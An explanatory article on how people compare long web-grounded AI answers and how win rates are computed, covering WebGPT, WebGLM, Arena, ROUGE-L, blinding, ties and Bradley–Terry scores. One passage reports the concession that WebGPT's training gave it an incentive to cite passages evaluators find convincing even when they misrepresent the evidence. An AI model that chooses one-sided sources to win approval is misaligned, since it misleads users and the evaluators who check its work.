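# Human preference ranking of long web-based answers: how win rates are computed and what they show

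## Why are long answers judged by asking people which is better?

A web-grounded answer is a reply of a paragraph or more that an AI system writes from pages it found on the web. Both chat assistants with a search function and research agents, which read many pages and return a full report, produce such answers. To find out which system answers best, researchers often show people several unlabelled answers to one question and ask which they prefer, sometimes including an answer written by a person. They then report each system's win rate, which is how often its answers won.

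Much of the early work concerns a few systems. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained to operate a text-only web browser. *WebGLM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a much smaller and faster model intended to give answers of similar quality. It has 10 billion parameters, while the largest WebGPT has 175 billion. The paper compares it with WebGPT and with the early 2023 version of Perplexity.ai, a public website that combined a language model with a search engine.

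These systems are all obsolete, but the method is still used. In *Search Arena & What We're Learning About Human Preference*, King, Miroyan and Wu announced a public platform, first opened in April 2025, where visitors compare search assistants directly. Angelopoulos, Darrell and colleagues (2025) released more than 24,000 paired conversations with such assistants, along with about 12,000 preference votes. By February 25, 2026, the live ranking from Arena (2026), which runs the platform, covered 22 models and drew on 247,944 votes. Agents that write whole reports are now judged the same way. *DSArena* (2026) collects votes on reports by data-analysis agents without telling voters which agent wrote each one.

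### From a question to a web-grounded answer

Nakano and colleagues show what WebGPT does with a question picked at random from ELI5, a dataset of questions and answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". A forum user had asked why people decided that certain words were "bad" and unfit for social settings.

At each step the model receives a written summary of the browser's state, with the question and the text of the current page. It replies with one command, which can be to search Bing, open a link, scroll, look for a phrase, or quote a passage. When the model quotes a passage, the software saves it with the page's title and domain. This repeats until the model ends the process or reaches a limit on actions or quoted text. The model then writes its answer from the question and the saved passages.

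WebGPT saved five passages for the question about bad words: three from a Vermont Public Radio page, one from a University of Virginia news site and one from the language-learning company Babbel. It answered that there is no single reason, since each word has its own history, but that such words tend to concern bodily functions or to insult people's religion, skin colour, ability or gender. The bracketed numbers after the sentences are citations, and the passages they refer to are sources. Here they refer to the second and third passages, both from the radio station. A source that backs a statement is said to support it, but the statement can still be false because the source may be wrong.

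Liu and colleagues later counted the commands behind 272 answers that OpenAI had published. For each answer, the largest WebGPT model ran about four searches, opened seven links and saved three or four passages on average. Their own system, WebGLM, follows a fixed sequence. It sends the question to Google once, downloads the pages in parallel, splits them into paragraphs and keeps the five that a small retrieval model ranks highest. A second model writes candidate answers from those paragraphs, and a third picks the best one. Finding the sources takes about five seconds, compared with an estimated 52 seconds for the largest WebGPT model.

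Two systems that search very differently will rarely find the same sources, let alone write the same sentences, but both may still answer well. This makes their answers hard to mark automatically.

### Marking an answer against a stored one

A program can mark answers to short factual questions. If the question asks for the capital of Florida, the program only has to check whether the system's answer matches the stored one, Tallahassee. A question about rude words has no single correct answer to match against. Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, give "What causes traffic?" as an example of a question with many plausible answers, often built on analogies. In the version of ELI5 they used, a question has 12 human answers on average.

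The obvious fix is to give partial credit for shared words, as the ROUGE family of scores does. Researchers first used ROUGE for summaries, and the variant ROUGE-L became standard for ELI5. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If that sequence has L words, the system's answer has n and the human answer has m, then precision is P = L/n and recall is R = L/m. The score in its usual balanced form is F = 2PR/(P + R), often multiplied by 100. When a question has several human answers, the highest score counts.

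This score can rank nonsense above a decent explanation. In an invented example, the stored answer to the traffic question is the ten-word sentence "Traffic builds up when too many cars share a road". The answer "Drivers brake, and everybody behind them brakes harder" is a decent explanation, but it scores 0 because it shares no words with the stored answer. The nonsense sentence "Too many cars share a birthday" scores 62.5. Five of its six words appear in the stored answer in the same order, so its precision is 5/6 and its recall is 5/10.

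Paragraphs are longer than this and the extremes even out, but good and bad answers then get similar scores. Krishna and colleagues tested this with two deliberately worthless methods. One copied the question five times, and the other used a random answer from the training data, which almost always addressed an unrelated question. They compared both with RAG and BART + DPR, two published systems that retrieve documents before writing, and with their own new system, which led the public ranking at the time.

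| Answer | ROUGE-L on ELI5 validation questions |
|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 |
| Random answer from the training data | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 |
| The question, copied five times | 20.0 |
| Longest human answer, scored against the other human answers | 21.2 |
| System by Krishna and colleagues | 24.4 |

On these validation questions, copying the question scored higher than both published systems, and the new system scored higher than the human answers. But when the researchers showed volunteers the new system's answer beside the longest human answer, in random order, the volunteers chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and called the rest ties. They said afterwards that both answers were often fluent and similar in style, but that one eventually went off topic.

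The human score of 21.2 is probably a little too low. Reddit users can read earlier replies before adding their own and may avoid repeating them, which would reduce the overlap between human answers. The metric is still flawed, because the result for the copied question does not depend on how Reddit users write.

Human comparisons can also miss faults, as the same study found. Krishna and colleagues replaced the documents their system had retrieved with random Wikipedia paragraphs. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2, and volunteers showed little preference: 40% chose the answer written with the retrieved documents, 33% chose the other, and 27% called a tie. The system was hardly using its documents, and neither the overlap score nor the side-by-side choice would have revealed this without the swap.

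More sophisticated automatic metrics than ROUGE did not solve the problem either. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) compared 12 automatic metrics with human judgments of long answers. None reliably matched people's overall preference, though a few showed promise on narrower qualities such as coherence.

Word overlap is a poor measure of an answer's quality because many other good answers would use different words, but it is decent evidence that a sentence came from a particular passage. Liu and colleagues used it to clean WebGLM's training data, which they built from answers that GPT-3 had written, many with wrong citation numbers. They matched each stretch of text to the source with which it shared the most words, corrected the numbers and threw out answers that overlapped too little with any source. This cut 83,000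 examples to 45,000.

Nakano and colleagues say they made human comparisons their main measure because ROUGE-L failed. Most current benchmarks for research agents use a newer method, in which another language model grades the answers. Human judgment is still the standard for these benchmarks, because someone has to check the model's grades. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) lists 12 benchmarks whose makers compared the automatic grades with human judgments. In half of them, the human judgments included choices between whole reports.

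### Rating one answer or choosing between two

An evaluator can rate a single answer on a scale, or compare two answers and say which is better.

Liu and colleagues used a scale from 0 to 3 to rate several qualities. For correctness, 0 means that the answer is missing, irrelevant or wrong, 1 that it is too fragmentary to count, 2 that it basically works but has a few mistakes or omissions, and 3 that it is perfect. The scale has no middle value, so evaluators cannot choose a neutral rating. Each answer is rated without comparing it to another, so a different team can rate a new system later and compare the scores, provided its evaluators read the scale in the same way.

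Evaluators apply rating labels differently. One may call an answer "fragmentary" when another would say it has "few mistakes", and some people are stricter than others. Asking evaluators to choose between two answers removes part of this problem. Suppose an evaluator's rating is the quality of the answer, q, plus a personal leniency, b. The ratings for answers A and B are then q(A) + b and q(B) + b, and b cancels when the same person compares the two. Differences in taste remain. If one evaluator cares most about completeness and another about brevity, they may choose differently however carefully they read. Xu and colleagues found such disagreement even among experts in the subject of the question, and they do not regard it as an error.

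Hwang and colleagues give further reasons to compare answers. Evaluators need not learn and apply precise definitions of each criterion, nobody has to define a single correct report, and seeing reports side by side can reveal small differences that a fixed scale would miss. In Liu and colleagues' own ratings, for example, the largest WebGPT averaged 2.89 out of 3 for correctness and WebGLM averaged 2.81, so a better system could score only slightly higher.

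The drawback is that a comparison doesn't measure how good either answer is. If both are bad, one can still win, so even many wins over weak rivals can't establish that an answer was worth reading. When an evaluator saw only one answer, Nakano and colleagues used a rating scale on which "bad" meant about as helpful as no answer at all, and "very bad" meant worse than none, for instance because the answer was misleading. Their comparisons let evaluators express degrees of preference through five options, from "A much better" through "Equally good" to "B much better", but these still measure only the gap between the two answers.

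A choice between two answers also doesn't show why the evaluator preferred one. Hwang and colleagues conclude that overall preferences are suitable for ranking whole systems, but that anyone assessing a particular quality, such as whether the sources support the claims, should ask evaluators about it separately. Xu and colleagues go further and want the field to move away from a single overall verdict.

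Comparing long answers isn't quick either. Krishna and colleagues' volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, needed about two minutes per pair and often did not know the subject well enough to judge whether an answer was right. They had the most trouble with answers that were partly right and then contradicted themselves. Today's reports take longer to compare. The experts whom Hwang and colleagues hired spent 45 to 50 minutes on each set of three.

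### Correctness, informativeness and truthfulness

Liu and colleagues used both methods, first rating the answers and then asking evaluators to rank them by quality, including "correctness, informativeness, and truthfulness". Correctness is whether an answer responds to the question and gets it right. Informativeness is how much useful, relevant content it gives. Truthfulness is whether its statements are true, even if they don't address the question.

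Take the question of why Tallahassee is the capital of Florida. According to a passage in WebGLM's training data, Florida chose it in 1824 because it lay halfway between St. Augustine and Pensacola, then the state's largest cities. Here are three invented answers:

- "It lay halfway between the two main cities, on the coast." The reason is right, so the answer is correct. It is thin, since it names neither city and gives no date, and it contains a falsehood, since Tallahassee lies inland.
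- "Tallahassee has a university." This is truthful, and it tells the person who asked nothing about the choice of capital.
- "In 1845 Congress moved the capital there from Miami, because the harbour could take the largest cotton ships." This offers a date, an actor, an earlier capital and a motive, all on the topic and all made up. Someone who cannot check it may well find it the most informative of the three.

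One could object that false content is never useful, so the last answer is not informative at all. TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, avoids this dispute by scoring truthfulness and informativeness separately. The reply "I have no comment" counts as truthful but not informative, and under one set of instructions GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions. When Nakano and colleagues shortened WebGPT's answers for this test, they accidentally left 74 of them empty, and all 74 counted as truthful.

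In Liu and colleagues' rating scheme, the qualities overlap more. Evaluators had to consider factual consistency when they scored correctness, so the first Tallahassee answer would probably lose a point for correctness too because of its false remark about the coast. Truthfulness was a yes-or-no mark, which evaluators left blank if they could not decide from their own knowledge. Answers had no separate score for informativeness. The scheme covered it indirectly, through how relevant the sources were and how much of their content was useful, and through a mark against answers that repeated themselves.

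## How is a blind ranking of several systems and a human answer carried out?

After having the answers rated one quality at a time, Liu and colleagues had evaluators rank whole answers against each other, which they call a Turing test. Their three-sentence description of the set-up is easy to follow but leaves out much that affects what the results mean.

### Five unlabelled answers to one question

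OpenAI had not released WebGPT, so Liu and colleagues could not ask it their own questions. They randomly selected 200 of the 272 questions on OpenAI's demonstration page. For each question, they took the published answers from the largest WebGPT model and a 13-billion-parameter version, then added answers from WebGLM and Perplexity.ai.

The researchers then shuffled the four systems' answers, deleted the citation marks and mixed in an answer written by a person. Evaluators ranked the five by quality, "such as correctness, informativeness, and truthfulness". Each ranking gives a result for all ten possible pairs, since an answer beats every answer ranked below it. The win rates, including WebGLM's 43% against the human answers, are calculated from these pairs.

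Shuffling the answers and deleting the citation marks both help blind evaluators to who or what wrote each answer. If WebGPT's answer always came second, evaluators would soon learn to recognise it. Citation marks could also identify the writer, because each system cites in its own way and a human answer with no citations would stand out.

This kind of blinding is never complete. Liu and colleagues print two sets of five answers with the citation marks removed, and both sets contain clues to who or what wrote them. One question asks why screens don't save energy by switching their pixels off to show black. The smaller WebGPT model's answer attributes its first sentence to somebody called Heap without explaining who that is, and has a closing quotation mark with no opening one. WebGLM's answer starts with a lowercase letter. The human answer describes energy cost as "not definitely related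 to brightness", which is slightly odd English. The lengths are also a clue, since the two WebGPT answers are nearly 170 words each, while the human answer is about 90 and Perplexity.ai's is 65.

An evaluator who has read dozens of such sets may start to recognise by these habits which system or person wrote each answer. That is less harmful than seeing their names. Few evaluators can have had an opinion of WebGPT, since they had no way to use it. But over several questions they could still come to expect, for example, that answers with stray quotation marks tend to ramble, and read the next one less patiently.

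### Why this is not a Turing test

Liu and colleagues' evaluators only had to say which answers were better, not guess which one a person had written. Their task therefore differed from a Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person. *Text Generation* (2024), a review of research on machine-written text, lists the Turing test as a way to measure how distinguishable human and machine text are.

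A 50% result means something different in a preference ranking than in a Turing test. A Turing test judge who picks out the human half the time is doing no better than chance, so the machine passes. When a system beats the human answer half the time in a ranking, evaluators liked the two equally often, but they may have recognized every human answer. A system that won 90% of the time would be easy to tell from a person, since a judge could identify it by choosing the better answer. "Blind preference ranking" would be a more accurate name for what Liu and colleagues did.

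### What the description leaves out

Liu and colleagues do not say how many people ranked each set of answers, or whether the fifteen people with master's-level education who did the separate ratings also did the ranking. If one person ranked each set, the result for that question depended on that person's taste. If several people did, the researchers must have combined their rankings, which can be done in more than one way.

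The ranking may also have been less blind if its evaluators had already done the separate ratings. For those ratings, the researchers put the different systems' answers and search results into one table per question, and evaluators scored the accuracy of the citations. The ratings covered all 272 questions, including the 200 in the ranking. Someone who had done them might remember an answer and what its sources looked like, even after the citation marks were deleted.

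The instructions are missing too, apart from the three qualities. The words "such as" leave that list open, and nothing indicates which quality should count most. In the invented Tallahassee example, an evaluator who puts truth first would rank the bare remark about the university above the made-up story about Miami and the cotton ships, while one who puts informativeness first and does not know the history would do the opposite. Both rankings would follow the instructions. It is also unclear whether evaluators could look anything up. If they relied on what they already knew, as they did when they rated truthfulness, a confident falsehood would not lower an answer's rank unless the evaluator happened to know it was false.

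A ranking can also allow ties. *WizardLM* (2023) describes a similar test of four chatbots, without web search, in which ten evaluators ranked shuffled answers and could give several the same place. The paper's model, also called WizardLM, beat ChatGPT in 28.0% of comparisons, lost in 40.8% and tied in about 31%. Without ties, its win rate could have been anywhere from 28% to 59%, depending on how evaluators ranked the answers they found equal.

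People also differ in how readily they call a tie. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgments, found that some evaluators never called a tie, while others did in up to 25.7% of comparisons. Those who called more ties tended to agree less with the group, and the paper interprets this as a sign that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But if ties are forbidden, an evaluator who sees no difference must choose on trivial grounds or at random.

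The most serious gap is the agreement rate, which is how often two evaluators make the same choice on the same pair. *Text Generation* urges researchers to report it because without it readers can't easily tell how reliable the judgments are. For example, WebGLM's 43% would be a solid finding about the answers if the evaluators nearly always agreed with each other and found the human answer better on 57% of the questions. But the same figure could come from evaluators who chose almost at random and leaned slightly towards the human answers, in which case it would be little evidence about the answers themselves.

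The same rankings can look mediocre or excellent depending on how ties are treated, so a published agreement rate should come with its tie rule. The experts hired by Hwang and colleagues to rank research reports agreed on 55.0% of pairs when a pair counted as a disagreement if one expert called a tie and the other had a preference. The researchers also report 82.9%, which they say gives half credit in such cases. But half credit for every disagreement would raise 55% only to 77.5%, so the rule behind the higher figure must have been more generous.

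### WebGPT's two ways of comparing a pair

Nakano and colleagues also compared WebGPT with human answers, but showed evaluators only two answers at a time. They used a detailed procedure for one kind of human answer and a minimal procedure for another.

| | Liu and colleagues | Nakano and colleagues, detailed | Nakano and colleagues, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers on view | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Author of the human answer | Not stated | Contractor using WebGPT's browser | Reddit user |
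| Citations on view | No | Yes | No |
| How evaluators check facts | Not stated | Against the sources supplied | With a search engine |
| Ties | Not stated | Count as half a win | Count as half a win |

In the detailed procedure, the human answers came from contractors who had researched the questions in the same text-only browser as WebGPT. Both answers therefore came with citations and quoted passages. The evaluator went through seven steps:

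1. Read the question, and skip it if it makes no sense or should not have an answer.
2. Read the first answer and its sources.
3. Rate how trustworthy the sources are.
4. Mark each claim in the answer for how well it is supported and how relevant it is.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on how useful their better and worse supported information is, and on coherence.
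7. Decide which answer is more useful overall.

A comparison took about ten minutes on average. For the final step, the instructions gave a rough order of priority, starting with whether an answer contained unsupported information, then whether it answered the core question, then whether it offered other helpful information. Coherence and citation errors came next, and irrelevant material usually came last. A claim counted as supported if a reliable source backed it or if it was common knowledge, so the made-up story about Miami would do badly. Evaluators did not have to do their own research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would be difficult and subjective.

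Evaluators could usually skip most of these steps. For most of the project, the software required every step only 10% of the time and otherwise required only the final verdict. Later the researchers also made the ratings for unsupported information and coherence compulsory. Evaluators may therefore have voted under the detailed procedure without checking each claim.

The evaluators were contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. They received a video and a long instruction document and completed a paid trial. The researchers did about 100 of the comparisons themselves and had every evaluator do the same ones. Evaluators agreed with each other 73% of the time and with the researchers 74% of the time. A comparison counted as half an agreement when only one of the two called it a tie. Of the 56 contractors who wrote or compared answers, the five busiest supplied about half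 of the data, so the results may lean towards the taste of a few people.

Nakano and colleagues used the minimal procedure to compare WebGPT with the highest-voted Reddit answers. They worried that their long list of criteria might not match what ordinary readers want, and that citations would reveal which answer was WebGPT's, since Reddit answers seldom have any. So they removed WebGPT's citations and sources and hired new contractors who had never seen the detailed instructions. These evaluators judged which answer was more accurate, which was easier to follow and which would help the questioner more.

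The instructions warned evaluators that an answer might contain subtly wrong or invented information. They told evaluators to use a search engine to check any claim that was not obvious, and not to open links in the answers. A statement counted as accurate if it had been true at any time in the previous ten years, so Barack Obama, Donald Trump and Joe Biden were all acceptable answers to a question about the current US president.

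The minimal procedure involves less paperwork but makes fact-checking harder. Evaluators using the detailed procedure can compare a claim with a passage on the screen, while those using the minimal one must first find the evidence themselves. Their success depends on their patience and knowledge of the subject.

Nakano and colleagues trust the detailed procedure more. They argue that checking facts without sources often takes expertise, even with a search engine, and that short instructions make it hard to know which criteria people applied. They also doubt that deleting the citations did much to hide which answers came from WebGPT, because its style differs from that of Reddit users. The contractors who used the browser wrote more like WebGPT, so evaluators would have found it harder to tell their answers from the model's.

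The minimal procedure is also worth keeping because new evaluators with short instructions are a better check on whether WebGPT's answers appeal to people who didn't help train it. WebGPT's developers had trained a scoring model on thousands of comparisons made under the detailed procedure. The largest WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and submitted the one this model scored highest, so its answers were selected to do well under that procedure. The human writers had instructions with very similar criteria, but no such model to choose among 64 drafts.

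### Ranking five answers or judging ten pairs

A joint ranking takes less work than comparing the answers in pairs. If m evaluators each judge every pair among n answers, they make m × n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. With five answers and one evaluator, that is ten comparisons per question, or 2,000 for Liu and colleagues' 200 questions. At ten minutes each, as in WebGPT's detailed procedure, they would take about 333 hours. The evaluator would also read each answer four times, making 20 readings per question instead of five.

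*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025), a study of ranking texts by media bias, recommends judging all pairs for almost every purpose when cost is not a constraint. Since it usually is, the study also simulates cheaper methods, including one that ranks small groups of texts and derives the pairwise results from each ranking.

An evaluator can read five one-paragraph answers in a few minutes and keep them all in mind. The five about black screens total roughly 600 words. Research reports are too long for this. Hwang and colleagues compared six systems but showed their experts only three reports at a time, and told them to read each one separately before awarding gold, silver and bronze medals. Each set of medals gave three pairwise results, so 200 sets gave 600. Visitors to Arena's platform see two answers and vote for one, call a tie or mark both as bad, an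 option that a plain ranking does not offer.

A joint ranking is always consistent, because an evaluator who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. Someone who judges the pairs separately can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because a different quality stands out each time. Five answers make ten pairs, and without ties the ten judgments can come out in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, of which only 5! = 120 match a ranking. A person who flipped a coin for every pair would therefore be consistent only about 12% of the time, so researchers could notice that something was wrong. If the same person ranked the five answers at random, the result would always be consistent, and researchers could detect the problem only by comparing it with a second ranking of the same answers. This is another reason an agreement rate from Liu and colleagues would be useful.

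A single mistake can also affect more comparisons in a ranking than in separate pairwise judgments. If an evaluator overlooks an invented claim and ranks that answer first, the answer wins all four of its pairs. An evaluator who judged the pairs separately would read the answer four times and might catch the claim on one of those readings.

On the other hand, seeing the answers together helps evaluators apply the same standard to each. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that people who saw two translations side by side marked the errors they shared more consistently than people who worked on one translation at a time. Similarly, an evaluator who finds a mistake in one long answer can look for it in the other four.

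Reading the other answers can also inform or mislead the evaluator about the subject. The larger WebGPT model's answer about screens cites a test in which a 17-inch LCD monitor used 22.6 watts to show white and 23.2 watts to show black. The smaller model's answer claims that all the test data show a slight saving with black on LCD screens. An evaluator who saw this claim only beside Perplexity.ai's vaguer answer might well accept it. An evaluator who sees all five answers has a reason to doubt it, because three of them contradict it.

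But answers that agree may not be independent. Of the three answers that contradict the claim, those from WebGLM and the larger WebGPT both describe "an array of thin-tube fluorescent bulbs" and continue in almost the same words, so they very probably drew on the same web page. An evaluator could easily count them as two separate pieces of evidence, and had no way to find out that they shared a source because Liu and colleagues had deleted the citations.

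Joint ranking seems reasonable for short answers and a handful of systems, provided that at least two people rank each set. Comparing answers in separate pairs works better when the answers are longer or when researchers want each judgment to rest on a careful check of the sources.

### Should evaluators see the citations?

Liu and colleagues removed the citation marks "for fairness", so evaluators had to judge the text itself. Citations can reveal who wrote an answer, and they may also impress evaluators who never open them.

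Evaluators who can't see an answer's sources lose the easiest way to check it. Nakano and colleagues point out that judging whether a claim is true can be very hard, especially if the claim is technical or vague, while judging whether a given passage supports it is much easier. Researchers can also write clearer rules for the easier task, which helps evaluators agree. Without sources, an evaluator has to know already whether a claim is true, look it up, or go by how convincing the answer sounds.

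Deleting the citations also hides differences between the systems that matter to anyone who wants to verify an answer. In Liu and colleagues' separate ratings, evaluators marked whether everything in an answer came from its sources. This was true of about 99% of the larger WebGPT's answers and 94% of WebGLM's, but only 73% of Perplexity.ai's. In the ranking, evaluators could not see whether a sentence was supported by a source or added from the model's memory.

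However, keeping the citations would not establish which answers are true. Nakano and colleagues concede that their procedure gives a model an incentive to pick passages that evaluators will find convincing, even if they don't fairly reflect the evidence. Checking each claim against such passages may make an evaluator more confident in approving a one-sided answer.

One way to keep the citations and still hide who wrote each answer is to have people write answers in the same browser as the model, with the same kind of citations, as WebGPT did. This is labor-intensive, since each human answer took about 15 minutes to research and write, and it doesn't work for answers that already exist on a forum.

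Arena uses a method that takes less work. It randomly shows citations in either a standard format or the provider's own style, so visitors can open the sources but cannot rely on the format to identify a system. Citation style did not significantly affect the votes. Randomizing the format works for Arena because all its answers come from search systems. If one answer had no citations, as a person's might, changing the format of the others would not disguise it.

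Putting all the answers in one format can also damage them. Hwang and colleagues did this with their reports so that no system would benefit from its style. Their experts then tended to rank the reports from Elicit, a commercial research assistant, lower than the automatic grader did. The researchers suspect that the reformatting was partly to blame, because it departed from the intended look of Elicit's reports. Deleting a few bracketed numbers is a much smaller change, but it also removes something the system's designers built the answer around.

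A study could also collect both judgments by having evaluators rank the texts without citations or sources, then showing them both and letting them revise their ranking. The first round would still hide which answer was written by a human, and the number of changes in the second would show how much evaluators had missed without the sources.

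## How do rankings become win rates?

Researchers turn rankings into win rates by splitting each ranking into pairs of answers and counting how often each system's answer ranked higher. A ranking of k answers contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so a ranking of five answers contains ten.

### From four rankings to a table

Take an invented study with four systems, P, Q, R and S, and a human answer, H. An evaluator ranks the five answers to each of four questions, best first:

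| Question | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | P H Q R S |
| 2 | H P Q S R |
| 3 | Q P H R S |
| 4 | H Q P R S |

On question 1, P beats H, Q, R and S; H beats Q, R and S; Q beats R and S; and R beats S. The other three questions give ten results each in the same way, so every pair of answers has met four times. The pairwise win rate of A against B is the share of these meetings that A won:

W(A, B) = (number of questions on which A ranks above B) / (number of questions)

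P ranks above H on questions 1 and 3, so W(P, H) = 2/4 = 50%. Q ranks above H only on question 3, so W(Q, H) = 25%. Each row of the full table below shows how often that answer beat the one at the head of the column. The last column gives the average win rate, the mean of the four pairwise rates in the row.

| | H | P | Q | R | S | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | – | 50% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 81.25% |
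| P | 50% | – | 50% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| Q | 25% | 50% | – | 100% | 100% | 68.75% |
| R | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 75% | 18.75% |
| S | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% | – | 6.25% |

When there are no ties, W(A, B) and W(B, A) add up to 100%, so half of the table follows from the other half.

The column under H gives the win rates against humans, which are 50% for P, 25% for Q and 0% for both R and S. R and S look equally bad in this column, although R beat S on three questions out of four. A 50% win rate also doesn't make two systems interchangeable. P had a 50% win rate against both H and Q, yet H beat Q on three questions out of four.

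If several people rank each set of answers, researchers have to choose how to combine the rankings. Suppose three evaluators rank every set, and on every question two of them put H above P while the third does the opposite. Counting each person's ranking separately gives H a win rate of 67%, which is the chance that a randomly chosen evaluator prefers H on a randomly chosen question. Taking the majority verdict on each question first gives H a win rate of 100%. Both figures are correct, but the second doesn't show that a third of the evaluators disagreed on every question.

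### The average win rate is the mean rank on another scale

An answer ranked r-th out of k has k − r answers below it, so it beats a share (k − r)/(k − 1) of its rivals on that question. Averaging over the questions replaces r with the mean rank:

average win rate = (k − mean rank)/(k − 1)

The average win rate is the mean of the pairwise rates over all rivals, and each pairwise rate is itself a mean over questions. Taking the mean over rivals first, as in this argument, gives the same result because every answer is compared with every rival on every question. Either way, the result is the total number of wins divided by the number of questions times (k − 1).

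In the example, P ranked first, second, second and third, so its mean rank is 2. Its average win rate is therefore (5 − 2)/4 = 75%, as in the table. H has a mean rank of 1.75, which gives an average win rate of 81.25%.

After a complete joint ranking, the average win rate adds no information to the mean rank. It averages results against all rivals in the study, though it may sound like a result against a single opponent. P's 75% comes partly from R and S, which it beat every time. Without those two rivals, its average would be 50%.

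The equation no longer holds when some pairs of models are compared more often than others, as on a public platform where models join at different times. A model compared mostly with weak rivals would then have an inflated share of wins. Arena plots an average win rate that assumes uniform sampling, so each rival counts equally no matter how often the two were compared.

### Three ways to count a tie

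If evaluators can call a tie, researchers have to decide what it is worth. In one set of 315 votes collected by Arena, search assistants won 126 contests against a model without web search, lost 90 and tied 99. With w wins, l losses and t ties, there are three common ways to calculate their win rate:

| Treatment | Calculation | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the ties | w/(w + l) = 126/216 | 58.3% |
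| Count a tie as half a win | (w + t/2)/(w + l + t) = 175.5/315 | 55.7% |
| Count only wins | w/(w + l + t) = 126/315 | 40.0% |

The last figure, a win rate of 40%, is the easiest to misread as a loss. Ties count for neither side, and the model without search won only 28.6% on the same basis. With this many ties, two evenly matched systems would each win about 34%, not 50%.

*WizardLM* also reported wins-only rates, 28.0% for its model and 40.8% for ChatGPT. The model's win rate would be 40.7% with ties dropped, or 43.6% with each tie counted as half a win. It still lost, but by much less than a reader would guess from "28%" alone.

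Dropping ties keeps 50% as the mark of two evenly matched systems, but hides how often people saw no difference. Suppose a system wins seven contests, loses five and ties 988. With ties dropped, its win rate is 58.3%, the same as the search assistants'. With each tie counted as half a win, it is 50.1%, which much better describes two systems that people could hardly tell apart. If a share τ of contests are ties, counting them as half wins instead of dropping them multiplies the win rate's distance from 50% by 1 − τ.

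Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, measured this effect on votes between chatbots, using pairs of models with at least 200 non-tied votes. The closest tenth of pairs had win rates within 13.3 percentage points of 50% when ties were dropped, within 10.5 points when ties counted as half a win for each model, and within 9.3 points when every tie counted against the same model of the pair. Lee drops ties in the main analysis and describes this as a best case.

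Counting a tie as half a win treats it as evidence that the two systems are equally good. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*. They studied three sets of Arena votes, one of them on search assistants, in which 30–40% of votes were ties. They had a language model rate 3,000 of the questions for difficulty and subjectivity. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones, where two models will often give the same answer. Ties were almost equally likely whether the two models' scores were close or far apart. A tie may therefore show only that the question was easy.

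Lee's data suggest the opposite. The median tie rate was 11.4% across all pairs of models, but 21.1% among pairs within ten points of an even split. Lee's tie rates are much lower than Tang and colleagues', so the two studies probably used different votes or counted different responses as ties. They also measured closeness differently. Lee used the models' head-to-head results, while Tang and colleagues used their overall scores. Both the question and the pair of models probably affect how often people call a tie, but neither study establishes how much a tie should count.

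For a comparison with human answers, counting each tie as half a win is probably the best default. A rate of 50% then means the two sides are even, their rates add up to 100%, and a small lead isn't exaggerated. The equation for the average win rate also still holds if tied answers are each given the average of the places they occupy. But it is safest to publish the numbers of wins, losses and ties, so that readers can calculate all three rates.

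### How consistent rankings can produce a circle

One person's ranking cannot contain a circle, but the majority of several rankings can. Suppose three evaluators rank answers A, B and C as follows:

- ABC
- BCA
- CAB

Two of the three evaluators rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Whichever answer a researcher declares the best, two of the three evaluators prefer another one. This is the Condorcet paradox from voting theory. It can arise from different priorities alone, even when no evaluator is confused or careless.

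Average win rates don't show the circular preference. Each answer has a mean rank of 2 and an average win rate of 50%, which looks like a three-way tie, although one answer wins 67% of the comparisons in every pair. Someone who reads only the averages would conclude that people have no preference between A and B.

If three people each picked one of the six possible orders of three answers at random, a circle would appear in 12 of the 216 combinations, or about 6% of the time. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, when all rankings are equally likely, the chance of a circle approaches certainty as the number of answers increases. Circles should be rarer in practice, because some answers are plainly better than others and real evaluators therefore agree more than random rankings would.

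Votes on chatbots suggest that a study can have a clear winner even when the order of the other systems is disputed. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined human votes from Chatbot Arena, the platform's general chat section. The preferences among the selected models did not fit a single consistent order, but GPT-4 beat each of the others more than half the time.

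When preferences are circular, one remedy is to stop assuming that everyone shares one order. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats language models' choices, which can also be circular, as a mixture of several internally consistent orders. The same idea could apply to human evaluators with different priorities, but it would need many more votes than a study with three rankings per question could supply.

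### One score per system

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the table of pairwise rates with one score for each system. It rests on an assumption about odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. A system that wins 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1. The model assumes that odds multiply along a chain:

odds(A over C) = odds(A over B) × odds(B over C)

If A beats B at 2 to 1 and B beats C at 3 to 1, then A should beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time.

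Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, collect many arguments for the model, including one that explains why odds should multiply. Suppose A and C never meet, but both meet B. It seems fair to call A better than C if A beats B and B beats C, and to call C better if C beats B and B beats A. Any other pair of results leaves the question open. If p(A, B) is the chance that A beats B, then the chance that the results favor A is p(A, B) × p(B, C), and the chance that they favor C is p(B, A) × p(C, B). Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that A beats B multiplied by the odds that B beats C.

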